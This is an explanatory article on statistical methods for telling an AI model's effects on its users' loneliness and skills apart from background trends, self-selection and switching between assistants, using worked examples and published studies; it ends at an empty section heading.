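# How to tell one AI model's effects on its users from wider social change

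## What it takes to say that a model changed its users

An AI assistant is a product that people talk to, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs on a model version, which is one particular trained model. The company replaces that version from time to time, often without changing the product's name. People use these assistants for work and shopping, and sometimes to talk about their worries. Over months of use, some people become more or less lonely, change an opinion, or gain or lose a skill. A researcher can record such changes fairly easily by asking the same questions at two dates, but finding the cause is harder. If an assistant's users report more loneliness than they did a year ago, the researcher still has to find out whether the model caused the increase.

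Saying that a model changed its users' loneliness requires knowing how lonely the same people would be today if they had never had the model. Nobody can observe this quantity, which is called the counterfactual. Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes. For each person, Y(1) is the loneliness score they would have today with the model, and Y(0) is the score they would have without it. The model's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A user's survey answer gives Y(1) and a non-user's gives Y(0), but nobody's answer gives both. Two users who each score 46 look identical in the data, but one might have scored 44 without the model and the other 49. In that case, the model made the first user lonelier by 2 points and the second less lonely by 3.

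Studies therefore go after averages. The usual target is the average effect among the people who actually have the model:

average effect on users = (average Y(1) among users) − (average Y(0) among users)

A survey of users gives the average of Y(1). The average of Y(0) has to be estimated from another source, such as other people or the same people at an earlier date, and research designs differ mainly in which source they use. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for working researchers, treats choosing the quantity to estimate as the first step of any causal analysis. Researchers also need to define "without the model", since a person without one model version may use an older version, a rival assistant or no assistant, and many people use several assistants anyway. The notation also assumes that one person's access to the model doesn't affect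 anyone else's score. This assumption fails if, for example, a man talks to his assistant instead of phoning his sister and her score changes as a result.

### Rival explanations

A model's users may have grown lonelier because people in general did. A change that would have happened to users without the model is a background trend, and there is one in loneliness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on surveys by AARP, an American advocacy group for older people, in which 40% of US adults aged 45 and over counted as lonely in August 2025, up from 35% in both 2010 and 2018. The rise happened sometime in the seven years between the last two surveys, a period that includes both the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT, and three surveys are too few to date it more closely. Loneliness also changes over shorter periods. The polling company Gallup recorded daily loneliness in the United States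 at 20% during 2024, three percentage points higher than at the start of that year. If an assistant's users had followed this national trend, they would have been lonelier by the end of those months, whatever its model was like.

People also decide whether to use an assistant and how much. Because of this self-selection, users differ from non-users before the model has affected them. A bereavement or a move to a strange city, for example, can make a person lonelier and also give them a reason to talk to a chatbot. Such an event is a confounder. It influences both whether people use the model and how they fare, which produces a correlation between the two even if the model has no effect. Comparing heavy users with light ones has the same problem, since people also choose how much they use it.

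The relationship between loneliness and chatbot use seems to run in both directions. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness. Whether chatbot use predicts loneliness therefore depends on the measure, and the researchers, whose analysis was exploratory, urge caution. As Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note more generally in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to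 the assistant because of it, or both.

Headlines tend to pick one causal direction. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, a news item published in August 2026 by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes research in which users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions may well have harmed these users, but people who have few social ties and feel low are also likely to seek such support.

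The average among a model's users may also change because different people are using it, even if no individual has changed. Among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could class as typically masculine or feminine, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Growth was especially rapid in low- and middle-income countries. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the user base was still shifting by age, country and inferred gender in the first quarter of 2026. If, hypothetically, users with feminine names averaged 45 on a loneliness scale at both dates and those with masculine names averaged 40, the overall average would still have risen from 41.85 to 42.6. Surveying the same individuals at both dates removes this problem, provided they all respond both times.

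Finally, something else may have happened at the same time. An economic slump, a bitter election or a long winter can change people's mood within months. The company may also have added a memory feature or changed its prices in the week it released the new model. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effects of the model.

Slow effects are the hardest to separate from these rival explanations. If a model made people lonelier overnight, their scores would jump on the release date, and background trends rarely jump on exactly that date. Effects on mood, belief or skill more plausibly build up over many conversations, so they look like a gradual background trend. If users' scores rise by half a point a month, the trend could account for all 0.5 points, or for 0.3 with the model adding 0.2, or for 0.7 with the model lowering scores by 0.2. Data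 on users alone fit all of these equally well. Li and colleagues point out that a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, whereas a gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance may leave nothing comparable to inspect.

Effects that develop slowly are also hard to attribute to one model. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that controlled trials usually last only weeks, while field studies can follow natural use for much longer but are open to confounding by outside events. A company may also replace the model version while an effect is still building up, so that any change measured in users at the end reflects more than one version.

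### Random assignment

The cleanest remedy is to recruit a group of people and decide who gets the model by, in effect, tossing a coin for each of them. Because the toss is unrelated to anyone's loneliness, temperament or family troubles, the two groups start out alike on average, both in the traits the researcher measured and in those nobody thought of. In the notation above, the average of Y(0) is the same in both groups apart from luck, so the group without the model can stand in for the counterfactual of the group with it. This removes confounding. It also removes shared trends, because both groups live through the same months. If wider social change adds 4 points to everyone's loneliness, those points cancel when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. Companies use the same logic in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product.

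Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of assistants, so the trial measured the effect of giving up assistants in general and cannot isolate the effect of any one model.

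A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect in this trial would be 1 point. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for loneliness, which implies an interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations. The true effect could be a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be worth knowing about, or close to zero.

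Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a trial, but uneven dropout can unbalance them. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Money may explain part of the gap, since people earned an $80 bonus for giving up assistants for two weeks and $5.71 for giving them up for one day. If the loneliest people in the one-day group quit, those who remained would look too contented, and the trial would understate the benefit of giving up assistants. It would overstate the benefit if the most contented people quit instead. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

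### Difference-in-differences

Often, access to a model isn't assigned at random. For example, a regulator may block an assistant in one country, or a company may release a model to some customers before others. The standard method for such cases is difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change between two dates when only one group gets the model in that period.

estimate = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

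Suppose that users go from 40 to 46 on a loneliness scale while a comparison group goes from 38 to 42. The comparison group rose by 4 points without the model, so the method assumes that users would have done the same, which makes their counterfactual score 44. The estimated effect is the users' change minus the comparison group's, or 6 − 4 = 2 points. Users began 2 points lonelier than the comparison group, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because a gap that stays constant drops out of the subtraction.

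The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without the model, the average score would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If the changes would have differed, the estimate is wrong by that difference.

estimate = true effect + (users' change without the model − comparison group's change)

If users would have gained 5 points anyway, the estimate of 2 is a true effect of 1 plus an error of 1. Now suppose users were already rising faster. Both groups stood at 34 a year before the model came out, and over that year users rose by 6 to 40 while the comparison group rose by 4 to 38. If the model has no effect and each group gains the same amount again the next year, users reach 46 and the comparison group 42, and the formula still gives 2.

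Researchers can catch this failure with a placebo test, which runs the same analysis where no effect should exist to see whether it finds one. Here they would apply the formula to the year before the release. The result is an effect of (40 − 34) − (38 − 34) = 2 before the model existed, so the original estimate is no longer credible.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The parallel trends assumption concerns how users would have fared after the release without the model. Nobody can observe that, so *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable. Similar trends before the release only make it more plausible. A small or noisy survey will also pass almost any placebo test, because it could not have detected a divergence. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends plotting the estimates for the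 earlier periods, checking whether the test had the power to detect a divergence that matters, and reporting how well the conclusion holds if the trends were not quite parallel.

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which kinds of self-selection the method can tolerate. Broadly, it works when people choose on the basis of lasting traits, but its estimate can be biased when they choose on the basis of passing circumstances. If habitually lonely people sign up for an assistant, their higher loneliness scores appear both before and after, and cancel out. If people sign up in the month after a break-up, their scores are unusually high at the start and would have come down anyway, so the estimate wrongly includes their recovery as a benefit of the model. If people sign up at the start of a long decline, the estimate wrongly includes that decline as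 harm from the model.

The estimate also depends on whether change is measured in points or percentages. The comparison group's rise from 38 to 42 is 4 points, or 10.5%. If the users would otherwise have risen by the same percentage rather than the same number of points, their counterfactual is 44.2 instead of 44, and the estimated effect drops from 2 points to 1.8. The difference is small here, but it grows when the groups start far apart.

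The estimate also depends on whom researchers average over. Baker and colleagues compared American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2014 with states that had not done so by 2019. When they counted every county equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the expanding states and by 9.1 in the others, for an estimated effect of 0.1 after rounding. When they weighted counties by adult population, the rises were 3.7 and 6.3, and the estimate became −2.6. The first estimate is for the average county and the second is for the average adult. Both 95% intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes whether the expansion changed the death rate. Researchers studying an AI assistant face a similar choice between the average user and the average hour of use, and a few very heavy users can account for most of the hours.

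### What each design borrows

The four numbers in the loneliness example give three different estimates of the model's effect, depending on how we estimate what the users' loneliness would have been in 2026 without the model. If we use the users' own past level, the effect is 46 − 40 = 6. If we use the comparison group's present level, it is 46 − 42 = 4. If we assume the users would have changed as much as the comparison group did, it is 46 − (40 + 4) = 2.

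 The designs in common use each make one of these loans, and each has its own condition for the loan to be sound.

| Design | Where the counterfactual comes from | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users against non-users at one date | The level among non-users | The choice to use the model has nothing to do with loneliness |
| Randomised trial or A/B test | People whom chance put in the other group, over the same weeks | Dropout does not make the groups differ |
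| Holdout group: users whom chance leaves without a change for a long time after others receive it | The held-out users, over months or years | Held-out users do not get the same change elsewhere |
| Natural experiment, such as a ban, an outage or a withdrawal | The change among people whose access stayed the same | Parallel trends |
| Staggered rollout, which reaches different groups at different dates | The change among users who are still waiting | Parallel trends between early and late groups, and no reaction before the release |
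| A change that reaches everyone at once | The users' own past, carried forward | Nothing else moved the outcome at that time |

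## What one model's effect means when people use several assistants

Suppose a person does 60% of their AI use on assistant A and 40% on assistant B. Using only A would raise their score on a skills test by 5 points compared with using no assistant, and using only B would raise it by 4. Assuming for simplicity that each assistant's effect is proportional to its share of use, the person's total gain is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 points.

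If the person stops using A and nothing replaces it, they keep the 1.6 points that come from B and lose 3. If B takes over all of A's share, they end up with 4 points and lose 0.6. Both figures correctly describe what A does for this person, so "the effect of A" is undefined until someone specifies what A is being compared with.

### Four comparisons

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, including the comparison. At least four estimands are relevant to a model like A, and they are useful for different decisions.

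| Comparison | Effect in the example | Decision it informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against its previous version | 0.3 points, if the old version was worth 4.5 | Whether the developer should launch the new version |
| A against rival B | 0.6 points | Which assistant a user should choose |
| A against no assistant | 3 points | Whether a user should do these tasks without an assistant |
| A's existence against a world without A | 1.1 points for this user, if B would have been worth only 3.5 without A as a competitor, plus any effects on other people | Whether a regulator should keep A off the market |

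When a regulator bans A after people have started using it, some of its use moves to B and some stops. If a share *s* moves to B, this person loses 0.6 × (5 − 4*s*) points, which is 1.8 when half of it moves. Knowing the quality of A is therefore not enough to work out the effect of a ban.

The sign of A's effect can also depend on what A is compared with. Suppose that full use of A adds 2 points to a person's loneliness score and full use of B adds 3. A is harmful compared with no assistant, but banning it would make this person lonelier if they switched to B.

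"No assistant" also needs a definition, because people without an assistant do something else instead. In the trial described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one group had ChatGPT but no search engine, and the "no AI" group had Google with its generative features switched off. Ordinary web search is probably close to what many people would go back to without an assistant. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed the desktop browsing of 2,041 American households that began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. From about 20 weeks after adoption, their use of traditional search engines was more than 20% lower than before.

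Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used chatbots and six in ten read these summaries. A study that blocks assistants but not the summaries still exposes its comparison group to a language model.

### How many people have a second assistant

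A rival can replace A more easily if people already use it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT, 77% had used Google's Gemini, and about a third each had used Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Across eight assistants, the shares add up to 292%, so the average person had used about 2.9 of them. Most people relied on fewer, and only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

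Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited from an online panel. Ipsos (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 2,021 US adults in March 2026 and asked about use in the past week. The shares it reports for each service add up to about 1.7 services per user. Even this figure includes some light contact, since 47% of the people who reported using Gemini had seen an AI summary in Google's search results.

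Company data on app and web use give lower figures. Fortune (2026), citing the analytics firm Apptopia, reported that one in five AI users used more than one app. According to the investment firm a16z, roughly 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in a given week in early 2026. For most of 2025, a16z had found that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users even visited another big provider. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% of its respondents, an unusually tech-savvy group, used two or more models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the period and from what counts as use. Fewer people use two assistants in the same week than in the same month. The monthly figure may be more useful for predicting what happens when an assistant disappears, because someone who opened Gemini three weeks ago already knows how to go back to it.

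The division of use between assistants also changes quickly. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of all prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026. If one person's use of A fell by that much in the example, the harm from losing A without a replacement would drop from 3.5 points to 2.5, even though the model hadn't changed.

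It is also a simplification to assume that an assistant's effect is proportional to its share of a person's prompts, because people may send each assistant the tasks it is best at. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding. Removing an assistant that a person uses only for its strongest task could be a bigger loss than its share of their prompts suggests.

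### What switching does to the data

A company normally sees only the use of its own products. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that people had donated for research. Of the donors, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month, but the researchers had no histories from those services. In records like these, a person who switches from assistant A to assistant B looks like someone who has stopped using AI. A researcher who sees A's use fall to zero and the test score fall by 0.6 points might conclude that A has little effect compared with no assistant, when the score fell so little because B has nearly the same effect.

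Trials can also miss people's use of other assistants. Zhao and colleagues had participants give up assistants for two weeks or one day, and checked for cheating by reading the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account. The list covered ChatGPT use on every device, but if someone used Gemini on a phone, the researchers knew only if that person told them.

An effect can also outlast the use that produced it. Suppose A makes a person 2 points lonelier over six months and the effect fades slowly. If they then switch to B, a survey of B's users will include loneliness that A caused. This is called carry-over, and it is a particular risk in trials where each participant uses one model and then another. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. This could be carry-over, or the two-week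 group may have kept using AI less. Its members reported doing so, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

Loneliness also fell more among participants who had been ChatGPT account holders for longer, but the time participants spent on AI each day made no detectable difference. The effects of several successive model versions may have built up in long-standing users, though early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

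Even a complete record of someone's use of one assistant may not show which model they talked to. A product can send some messages to a different model version, such as when a user reaches a limit. When Ipsos asked AI users how often they were switched to a less capable or slower version, 18% said at least once or twice a month and 25% weren't sure. If an A/B test gives one group a new version but 20% of that group's messages go to the old one, the test will show about 80% of the new version's effect. The company can correct for this using its own logs. Outside researchers need the model's name for each answer, and some exported chats include it.

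People often choose when to switch models, but an event can also force a switch, as when Claude Fable 5's suspension in 2026 moved its users to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined an early case of switching in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for using ChatGPT models on a public website. The site offered GPT-3.5 throughout and added GPT-4 in October 2023. They found 246 users with more than three sessions on each model.

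Zhu and colleagues compared how these people worded their requests, ignoring their topics. They used a language model to turn each wording into a list of numbers, then calculated the distance between lists, with 0 meaning identical wording. Distances within a user's last few GPT-3.5 sessions clustered near zero, while distances between those sessions and the same user's first few GPT-4 sessions centred between 0.1 and 0.2, a statistically significant difference (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶). They suggest that the new model led people to explore again after their habits had settled.

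The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show why people switched when they did. Someone who starts a new job might try GPT-4 that week and also begin writing different kinds of request. Sessions further apart in time may also differ more, even without a switch. A placebo test could check this by comparing one run of sessions with the next among people who stayed with GPT-3.5. The researchers say their data can't support causal claims. They also identified users by anonymised internet address, so one "user" could be several people sharing a connection.

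### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Random assignment solves the problem of timing, but researchers can usually randomise only an offer. Some people who receive it won't use the model, and some who don't receive it will find the model anyway. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcome between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the model. It suits a company deciding whether to make the offer, since its customers will show the same mix of interest and indifference.

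To learn what use does, researchers estimate the complier effect, which is the average effect among people who use the model if they get the offer and don't otherwise. The formula is a ratio:

complier effect = (average outcome with offer − average outcome without) ÷ (share using with offer − share using without)

Suppose a company offers A to a random half of a group. 70% of the offered half use it, compared with 20% of the other half. The offered half's average test score is 1 point higher. About 20% of people would use A either way and 30% would never use it, so the offer changes nothing for them. The whole difference must come from the remaining 50%, the compliers, so their average gain is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 points.

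That reasoning needs several assumptions. Chance must decide who gets the offer, and the offer must change how many people use A. If it raised use by only 2 percentage points, an error of 0.1 points in the numerator would become an error of 5 points in the estimate. The offer must not lead anyone to do the opposite of what it encourages, and one person's offer must not affect another person's score. The offer must also affect the outcome only through use of the model. This assumption fails if, for example, the offer comes with a cash bonus that improves people's mood.

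Zhao and colleagues' trial shows how the last assumption can fail. Its loneliness result of −0.10 standard deviations is an intention-to-treat effect, because it includes people who broke the rules. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% avoided AI for the whole period. If nobody in the one-day group would have avoided AI that long without being asked, dividing −0.10 by 0.81 gives an effect of about −0.12. But this treats a person who first used AI on day 13 as if the previous twelve days had done nothing, so it probably overstates the effect. The prospect of an $80 bonus might also have affected how people felt, whether or not they followed the rules.

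When people have several assistants, the complier effect compares A with whatever the compliers would have used otherwise. Suppose the compliers would use only A if they got the offer. With the values from the first example, those who would otherwise have no assistant gain 5 points, and those who would otherwise use B gain 1. If half would otherwise use B, the complier effect is 3. If nine in ten would, it is 1.4. Two well-run trials of the same model could therefore give very different results because they took place in different years, or in countries where B's popularity differs. Researchers can make the results comparable by asking participants what other assistants they use, and ideally by recording that use.

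### When one person's access affects another

Interference means that one person's access to a model changes another person's outcome. In open-ended answers from the two-week group in Zhao and colleagues' trial, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The friends and colleagues they turned to also had more company, but the trial didn't measure their loneliness.

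A simple model shows what this does to an ordinary user-level test. Let a person's outcome change by *d* if they have A themselves, and by *s* × (the share of the people around them who have it). If a test gives A to a random half of a connected population, then on average

people with A: *d* + 0.5*s*  
people without A: 0.5*s*  
difference: *d*

If everyone gets A, however, the average changes by *d* + *s* compared with a world where nobody has it, and the test does not measure *s*.

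Suppose A makes each user 2 points lonelier because they phone their friends less, and the missed calls add a total of 1 point to those friends' loneliness. The test gives 2 points, but the effect on the population is 3 points per user, so the test understates the harm. Now suppose A writes better job applications, and each user gains 2 points of success. The number of jobs is fixed, so these gains cancel out when everyone has A. The test again gives 2 points, but the effect on the population is 0.

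The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as schools, workplaces or towns. Either everyone in a town gets A or no one does, so most of a person's friends have the same access as they do. The difference between towns with A and towns without it is then close to *d* + *s*, though not exact, because some people have friends in other towns.

Randomising whole towns makes the estimate less precise. People in the same town resemble each other and live through the same local events, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred people from all over the country. With groups of equal size *m*, and a correlation *ρ* between the outcomes of two people in the same group, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 10,000 people in 100 towns of 100, with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the trial is only as precise as one that randomised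 about 1,700 people individually. That loss could determine whether the trial detects an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

Some interference extends beyond a single town. Padilla and colleagues found that people who adopted chatbots visited Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, much less than before, and that smaller websites in general lost traffic. If fewer visitors lead to fewer answers, programmers who have never used an assistant are worse off too. A user-level test would then overstate how much assistants help compared with a world without them, because the people without access score lower than they would if assistants didn't exist. Randomising towns wouldn't correct this, since programmers in every town rely on the same site.

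## Heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of ChatGPT and its users' emotional lives. One examined ordinary use, and the other was a randomised trial. In both, very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence and had less contact with other people. In the trial, they were also lonelier. But the trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so heavy and light users may have differed for reasons other than their use. Much of the press coverage nonetheless suggested that ChatGPT was making people lonely.

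### The platform study

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any one day counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. The "control users" were a random sample of people with voice mode. They also used ChatGPT, so the study compares heavy use with ordinary use and has no group of non-users.

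To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model check the conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content. They kept only the resulting labels, and nobody read the conversations. Power users' conversations generally showed more of these signs. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs, while most people used ChatGPT for fairly neutral or practical purposes. The labels describe what people talked about, not necessarily how the conversation affected them. A man who tells ChatGPT that he misses his late wife could trigger the loneliness label whether he ends the conversation feeling better or worse.

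In November 2024, 2,333 control users and 1,743 power users answered a pop-up survey, and the researchers linked their answers to usage records. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to respond. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

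The rule for selecting power users also makes their later use of ChatGPT hard to interpret. People who qualify on an exceptionally busy day will probably use it less in the following weeks, whatever the model is like.

### The four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use GPT-4o for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations, making nine conditions of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or otherwise unhealthy use.

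In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. However, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Participants decided for themselves how long to use it, so this result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

The conditions may have had small effects even though none were significant. With about 327 people each for text and the two voices, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between any two of them would extend roughly 0.15 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If people's final scores correlated at 0.8 with their starting scores, adjusting for the starting scores would narrow this to about 0.09. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

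The first version of the paper, which the press reported on, was more favourable to the voices. Phang and colleagues summarised it as finding that voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration", meaning that the analysis compared people who had spent the same number of minutes with the chatbot. The main models in the revised version adjust only for starting score, age and gender.

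Comparing people with equal minutes of use can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned condition may affect how long people talk. Suppose some contented people would give up on typing after a minute but keep chatting with an engaging voice. Among people who use the chatbot for ten minutes a day, the voice group will then have a larger share of contented people than the text group. The voice will appear to reduce loneliness even if it doesn't change how lonely anyone is.

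Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the research. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, linked ChatGPT to reduced loneliness, because the trial's participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start.

Neither conclusion follows from the trial. All 981 people used the chatbot, so their scores can't show what would have happened without it. A group without a chatbot might have improved just as much or more, perhaps because the season changed or because people answer a questionnaire differently the second time. The DeepLearning.AI article mentions the missing comparison group. Fang also mentioned it and, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, was wary of people concluding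 that more use would necessarily harm them.

### How self-selection produces the correlation

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and that using a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Lonely people are more drawn to chatbots, so half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of everyone else.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Share who are lonely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
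| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 180 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 720 | 820 | 12% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

In this example, heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely as everyone else, although the chatbot has made nobody lonely. The correlation would remain even if the chatbot helped. If heavy use relieved the loneliness of 40 of the 100 lonely heavy users, 60 of the 180 heavy users would still be lonely. That rate, 33%, is nearly three times the rate among everyone else.

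This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect, loneliness, influences the supposed cause, heavy use. It can occur alongside confounding and a real effect of the chatbot. *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, a press item on the MIT Media Lab's website, has a causal headline but explains in its first paragraph that lonely people may simply be more likely to seek emotional bonds with a chatbot.

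### What controls and repeated surveys can fix

One remedy is to compare people who were equally lonely at the start, as Fang and colleagues did by adjusting for starting scores. In the example above, this would work perfectly if the starting survey measured loneliness without error, because heavy users and others who started equally lonely would also finish equally lonely.

Now suppose that the starting survey misclassifies one person in ten, at random. It records 740 people as not lonely, but 20 of them are. Of those 20, 10 become heavy users, as do 72 of the 720 who aren't lonely. Four weeks later, an accurate survey finds that 10 of the 82 heavy users are lonely, or 12%, compared with 10 of the other 658, or 1.5%. Heavy use appears to have made people lonely, but all 20 were already lonely when the first survey misclassified them.

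Starting scores also can't account for what happens later. If someone's relationship ends in the second week of a trial, they may become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot every evening. They will then count as a heavy user who became lonelier than people with the same starting score, even though the breakup caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

Surveying people repeatedly helps establish which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, held four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes.

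Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on the single question about emotional isolation but not on the broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and so did people who felt less connected.

The two measures may disagree about the effect of chatbot use because isolation and connection are different things. But the researchers describe the broader measure as more stable. If the single question is also less accurate, it will more often miss people who are already lonely, which could create a false effect of chatbot use, as in the faulty survey above. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

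Even when the order of events is measured perfectly, chatbot use can come before isolation without causing it. For example, someone in a failing marriage might start confiding in a chatbot in March, separate in May and report being isolated in July. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, moves and other major events, which helps, but these questions can miss a slow decline before the event. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have been changing in different ways from those who stayed.

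### Checking the methods against randomised answers

Researchers can test these methods where they also have results from a randomised experiment. Young and Dillon (2026) did this for a new Microsoft Windows feature in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. In December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random subset of computers. Owners of other computers could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. Their computers tended to get more use than the rest, so a simple comparison mixed the effect of the feature with differences between users.

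Young and Dillon measured two aspects of the computers' performance. For one, careful adjustment for the available information about computers and users reproduced the randomised result. For the other, which the feature was designed to change, their best methods estimated a 54% fall in the probability of the outcome, when the true fall was 43%. This estimate passed a common sensitivity test, which checks whether a plausible unmeasured confounder could reduce the effect to zero. The test correctly indicated that the effect was real, but the estimate was still about a quarter too large. One warning sign was that the available information explained almost none of the variation in that outcome.

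Adjustment can also make an estimate worse. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, studied Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays advertisements between songs. From 2014 to 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising. The researchers then tried to reproduce the experiment's results using only the 18 million listeners with the normal advertising settings, whose exposure still varied for ordinary commercial reasons.

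| Method | Effect of one extra ad per hour on listening time | Effect on the share who end up paying for the ad-free version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | +0.145 percentage points |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −0.097 percentage points |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −0.145 percentage points |

More advertising led some listeners to pay for the ad-free version, but both observational methods indicated that it discouraged them from doing so. Adjustment moved both estimates further from the truth. Without the experiment, Pandora would have had little reason to doubt the wrong answer about subscriptions, since people annoyed by advertisements might well lose interest in the whole service.

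Goli and colleagues also compared the same listeners at two dates, 20 months apart. This removes every difference between people that stays constant, but it gave a 6.6% fall in listening time, compared with 2.3% in the randomised data for similar listeners. They suspect reverse causation, because advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement. Someone who starts listening all day uses up the available advertisements and hears fewer per hour, which the analysis would have counted as an effect of advertising on listening.

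Similarly, if people talk to a chatbot more in the months when they are lonelier, comparing each person's heavy months with their light months will make the chatbot look harmful even if it isn't. The results from Pandora's listeners and Windows computers don't measure how large this error is for loneliness, but they show that a large sample and a long list of controls can fail to prevent it.

### When a correlation is enough to act on

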